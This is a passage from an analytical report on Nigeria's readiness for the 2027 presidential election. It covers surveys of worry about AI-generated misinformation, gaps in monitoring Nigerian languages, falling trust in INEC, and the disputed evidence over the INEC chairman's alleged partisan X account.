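The mock election took place seven weeks before the presidential vote. Premium Times reported that by 10 a.m., an hour and a half after the official opening, voting had started at 65 per cent of the units Yiaga observed. INEC still has time to improve how it delivers materials, but it would have much less chance to repair a serious software fault. The neis.ng page also gave INEC unplanned practice in responding to false results. Its denial came the next day, which was soon enough for a mock election but would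 be far too slow on the night of the real one.

### What do voters worry about, and do they check?

In April and May 2026, SBM Intelligence, a Nigerian research firm also known as SB Morgen, surveyed 829 people in eight states across all six of Nigeria's geopolitical zones. The firm combined the answers with desk research on the law, platform policies and how Nigerians get their news.

SBM Intelligence's *The Algorithm and the Ballot Box* (2026) found, according to its own summary, that 66.5 per cent of respondents were extremely or very concerned about AI-made political misinformation. Concern was similar across ages, sexes and levels of education. When asked how they check political claims, 53.3 per cent said they compare them with other news sources, 20.9 per cent said they search online, and about 12 per cent said they do not check at all.

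The South East, where most people are Igbo, stood out:

| Answer | All respondents | South East |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI-made misinformation | 66.5% | 38.9% |
| Social media is the main source of political news | 52.1% | 82.5% |
| Does not check political claims | About 12% | 42.7% |

SBM calls this the "Southeast Paradox", because the people most exposed to false material were the least worried about it. The finding probably rests on few people. The survey covered eight states across six zones, so most zones must have had only one state in it. If the South East had an eighth of the sample, about 104 people, the 42.7 per cent would be 44 people, with a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. On that assumption, about 8 per cent of everyone else said they do not check. The gap is too large to be chance, but one state may not represent the whole zone.

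SBM also exaggerates its own result when it says "almost no one" in the South East cross-checks what they read. Fewer than half of its respondents there said they skip checking. But people tend to overstate their good habits in surveys, so the national share who skip checking is probably higher than the reported 12 per cent.

### Languages and private messages

SBM says INEC monitors almost entirely in English and fact-checkers work mostly in English, while anyone can now generate convincing fakes in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin. Bakare made a similar argument, imagining one group using Hausa posts to raise tension in Kaduna and Yoruba posts to cause unrest in Ibadan at the same time.

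The official replies to this criticism are weak. INEC plans to add Nigerian languages to its AskINEC chatbot, which answers questions but does not look for fakes. Neither INEC nor NITDA appears to have published a list of the languages its staff or software can monitor. Google has admitted that its detection is unreliable in Nigerian languages, so INEC cannot assume that the platforms will catch the fakes it misses. This is probably the best-supported criticism about capacity, although SBM has not published a test of INEC's monitoring.

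An estimated 95.1 per cent of Nigerian internet users use WhatsApp, according to TechCabal, but NITDA does not intercept its encrypted messages. That is the right policy, since a government able to read private chats during an election could spy on its opponents, but it means officials must rely on people to report what they receive.

Telecom operators could help without reading anyone's messages. If INEC's proposed coalition included them, they could text the correct election date to every phone in an affected state, in the main local language. INEC would need to publish the same text on its website, because a forger could send a similar one.

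### How much do Nigerians trust INEC?

Several organisations have asked Nigerians about this. Before the 2023 election, the African survey network Afrobarometer found that trust in INEC had fallen by 12 percentage points since 2017 (*Nigerians want competitive elections but don't trust INEC*, 2023). Yiaga interviewed 1,500 people by telephone in December 2025 (Legit.ng's *Yiaga Africa Speaks Ahead of 2027 Polls*, 2026). It later surveyed 2,470 adults and released the results in October 2026, according to allAfrica. The civil society group CAPPA published its figures at the end of November (Olabiyi's *88% of Nigerians fear electoral violence ahead of 2027 polls*, 2026).

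| Survey | Published | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Afrobarometer | February 2023 | 23% trusted INEC "somewhat" or "a lot" |
| Yiaga, first round | January 2026 | 45% were confident that INEC could hold a credible election |
| Yiaga, third round | October 2026 | 34% were confident in INEC |
| CAPPA | November 2026 | 36.9% trusted the electoral process |

The Afrobarometer figure is not directly comparable with the others, because trusting an institution "a lot" is different from expecting it to run one credible election. Yiaga's two rounds are safer to compare, and they show a fall of 11 points in ten months. With samples of that size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about three points, so the fall is probably real, unless Yiaga changed its question or method.

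Survey results can vary widely with wording and sampling. CAPPA reported that 87.8 per cent of Nigerians feared electoral violence, while the headline figure from Yiaga's October survey was 61 per cent, according to Vanguard. Low trust in election commissions is also common elsewhere in Africa. Across 38 countries, only 38 per cent of people trusted theirs, according to Afrobarometer figures in Africa Briefing's *Africans back elections but mistrust commissions*.

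Leadership reported from Yiaga's first round that distrust was concentrated in the south, particularly the South-South and South-East, while trust was high in the north. INEC's corrections may therefore be least convincing in the zone where SBM found the least checking. Yiaga's director, Samson Itodo, blamed the distrust on experience of past elections, including result sheets that officials had filled in before the vote (Arise's *YIAGA Africa*).

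Explaining recent electoral reforms may raise voters' confidence. In the first round, 76 per cent of respondents did not know about the reforms, but 64 per cent of those who knew about them said they had become more confident about voting as a result. People who follow electoral reform may have been more trusting to begin with, so publicity might not raise other people's confidence as much.

INEC's leaders admit that it has a trust problem. In March, Amupitan asked the National Peace Committee, which encourages candidates to keep the peace, to help rebuild trust (INEC's *Prof. Amupitan Seeks NPC’s Support to Rebuild Trust, Safeguard Credible 2027 Elections*, 2026). Bayode admitted at the regulators' meeting in May that confidence had seriously eroded, and said INEC could restore it only by repeatedly holding credible elections. INEC also conceded that it should have explained the limits of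 IReV more clearly in 2023.

The same meeting discussed why INEC had quoted 1.5 billion naira for certified copies of voter registers and polling-unit documents, which a law firm had requested in October 2025. INEC said this was the cost of printing and certifying millions of pages, which may well be true, but few citizens could pay that much to check its records. In early December, Usman Bugaje, an opposition vice-presidential candidate, called on INEC to open its work to scrutiny before the vote, as Diarra (2026) reported in *Nigeria's Election Body Faces Trust Gap*.

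### The dispute over the chairman's X account

In April 2026, screenshots spread that appeared to show an X account called @joashamupitan supporting the ruling APC in 2023. On 18 March that year, the party's youth leader, Dayo Israel, had celebrated a win in a largely Igbo part of Lagos, and the account appeared to have replied "Victory is sure". Other posts attributed to the account backed Tinubu and criticised Obi's supporters. If Amupitan wrote the posts, the man who will declare the winner in January has openly supported one of the candidates.

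On 10 April, INEC called the allegation a total fabrication, said Amupitan had no account on X and promised to prosecute the impostors. The same day, whoever controlled the account renamed it @Sundayvibe00, then locked it and labelled it a parody.

Reporters at FactCheckHub looked for evidence of who owned the X account. They took Amupitan's phone number and email addresses from a CV that a news site had published, then started X's account-recovery process, which shows partly hidden contact details. One phone number and two email addresses closely matched his, according to ICIR's *Digital footprints link INEC Chairman to pro-APC X account* (2026). The match is fairly strong evidence that the account is linked to his contact details, but it does not prove that he opened the account or wrote the posts. An impostor could have copied the details from the CV, although X normally asks new users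 to confirm an email address or phone number with a code. The reporters acknowledged that only X's records, such as login history and devices, could establish ownership.

Later that month, INEC announced that a forensic investigation had cleared Amupitan. The investigators found no link between the account and his verified email addresses, and judged the posts "technically impossible" (Telegraph.ng's *Forensic probe shows Amupitan’s alleged X account fake*, 2026). Their main evidence was that the reply appeared 13 minutes before the post it answered. They also found no trace of the account in the Internet Archive before April 2026 (News Central's *INEC Confirms Amupitan Cleared of Fake Partisan Posts*, 2026).

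The argument about the 13 minutes does not work. Gbenga Sesan, who heads the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, pointed out that Israel's post was labelled "Last edited 4:18 PM". The Whistler's *Amupitan* (2026) reported that another X user had shared screenshots that put the original version at 4:02 and the reply at 4:05. INEC's investigators had apparently compared the reply with the edited version. The screenshots could be forged, but the 4:18 edit alone shows that a reply at 4:05 was possible.

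Sesan also noted that the Internet Archive does not save every post and that users can delete their replies. The missing records are therefore weak evidence that the reply never existed.

Reports also disagreed about the account's age. Telegraph.ng reported INEC's finding that it dated from September 2022, while Peoples Gazette (2026) checked the account and concluded it was created in April 2026. The two reports may describe different accounts. Once the owner of the old account changed its name, somebody else could take @joashamupitan, and Sesan said a new account with that name had appeared in April.

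The cybersecurity specialist Charles Awuzie called INEC's report "conclusion-heavy but evidence-light" and said it contained no login records, device data or description of its tools (Idakwo, *Forensic Report On INEC Chairman Sparks Credibility Debate Among Cybersecurity Experts*, 2026). He thought Amupitan could still be innocent. INEC also refused to name its investigator (News Central, *INEC Withholds Identity of Investigator Linked to Pro-APC Post*), so nobody could check that person's qualifications or independence.

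Amupitan repeated his denial at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, on 12 November. According to NigerianEye's *I never owned, operated pro-Tinubu X account, says Amupitan* (2026), he said he had an independent report and had referred the matter to the police and the Department of State Services. He said he had tried to contact X but found no way to do so without an account. He also said the two agencies had investigated other allegations, including a claim that he had been on Tinubu's legal team, and found them untrue. He did not announce an arrest or a finding from either agency about the X account.

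It is therefore still unknown who ran the account. X could probably settle this by giving investigators its login records, but many Nigerians might still want someone outside the government to confirm the answer.

Amupitan thinks his opponents used the allegation to weaken INEC, and noted that it surfaced around the time of a court ruling in a leadership dispute within the opposition ADC. Atiku Abubakar accused Amupitan of undermining opposition parties through actions that could deepen the ADC's crisis (Business Hallmark's *Atiku accuses INEC chairman of partisanship over ADC leadership dispute*, 2026). The timing suggests that somebody had a political motive to circulate the screenshots, but they could still be genuine.

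### Would voters believe a correction?

The quarrel has grown more heated as the vote approaches. On 30 November, Obi, now the presidential candidate of the Nigeria Democratic Congress, proposed that opposition candidates meet Amupitan, whom he called a "master rigger", to ask whether INEC was ready. According to allAfrica, INEC called the remark reckless and unsubstantiated and reminded politicians that the Electoral Act bans abusive campaign language.

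INEC also defended Amupitan's record, saying he had overseen 20 elections since October 2025, with results on IReV and winners from several parties. This is good evidence against the charge that he always favours the ruling party, especially since an opposition governor kept his seat in Osun. It is a weaker guide to a presidential race, where the stakes are much higher and INEC must collate results from the whole country. Obi gave no evidence for his accusation in the reported remarks. However, INEC's legal officers prosecute offences under the Electoral Act, so a critic could hear its reminder about abusive language as a threat.

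Akintunde Babatunde of CJID told Deutsche Welle that he fears, as Amupitan does, that people will come to doubt authentic information. A voter who already thinks INEC is partisan might even take its denial of a damaging recording as confirmation that the recording is real.

How much this matters depends on what INEC has to correct. Voters can check a false resignation by seeing that Amupitan is still doing his job, and they can compare a forged result sheet with party agents' photographs, so neither check requires much trust in INEC. A fake recording of a collation officer is much harder to correct, because INEC would be defending its own staff with evidence that most people cannot assess. INEC would be more likely to persuade them if it named the experts who examined the recording and published their methods, neither of which it did properly in April.
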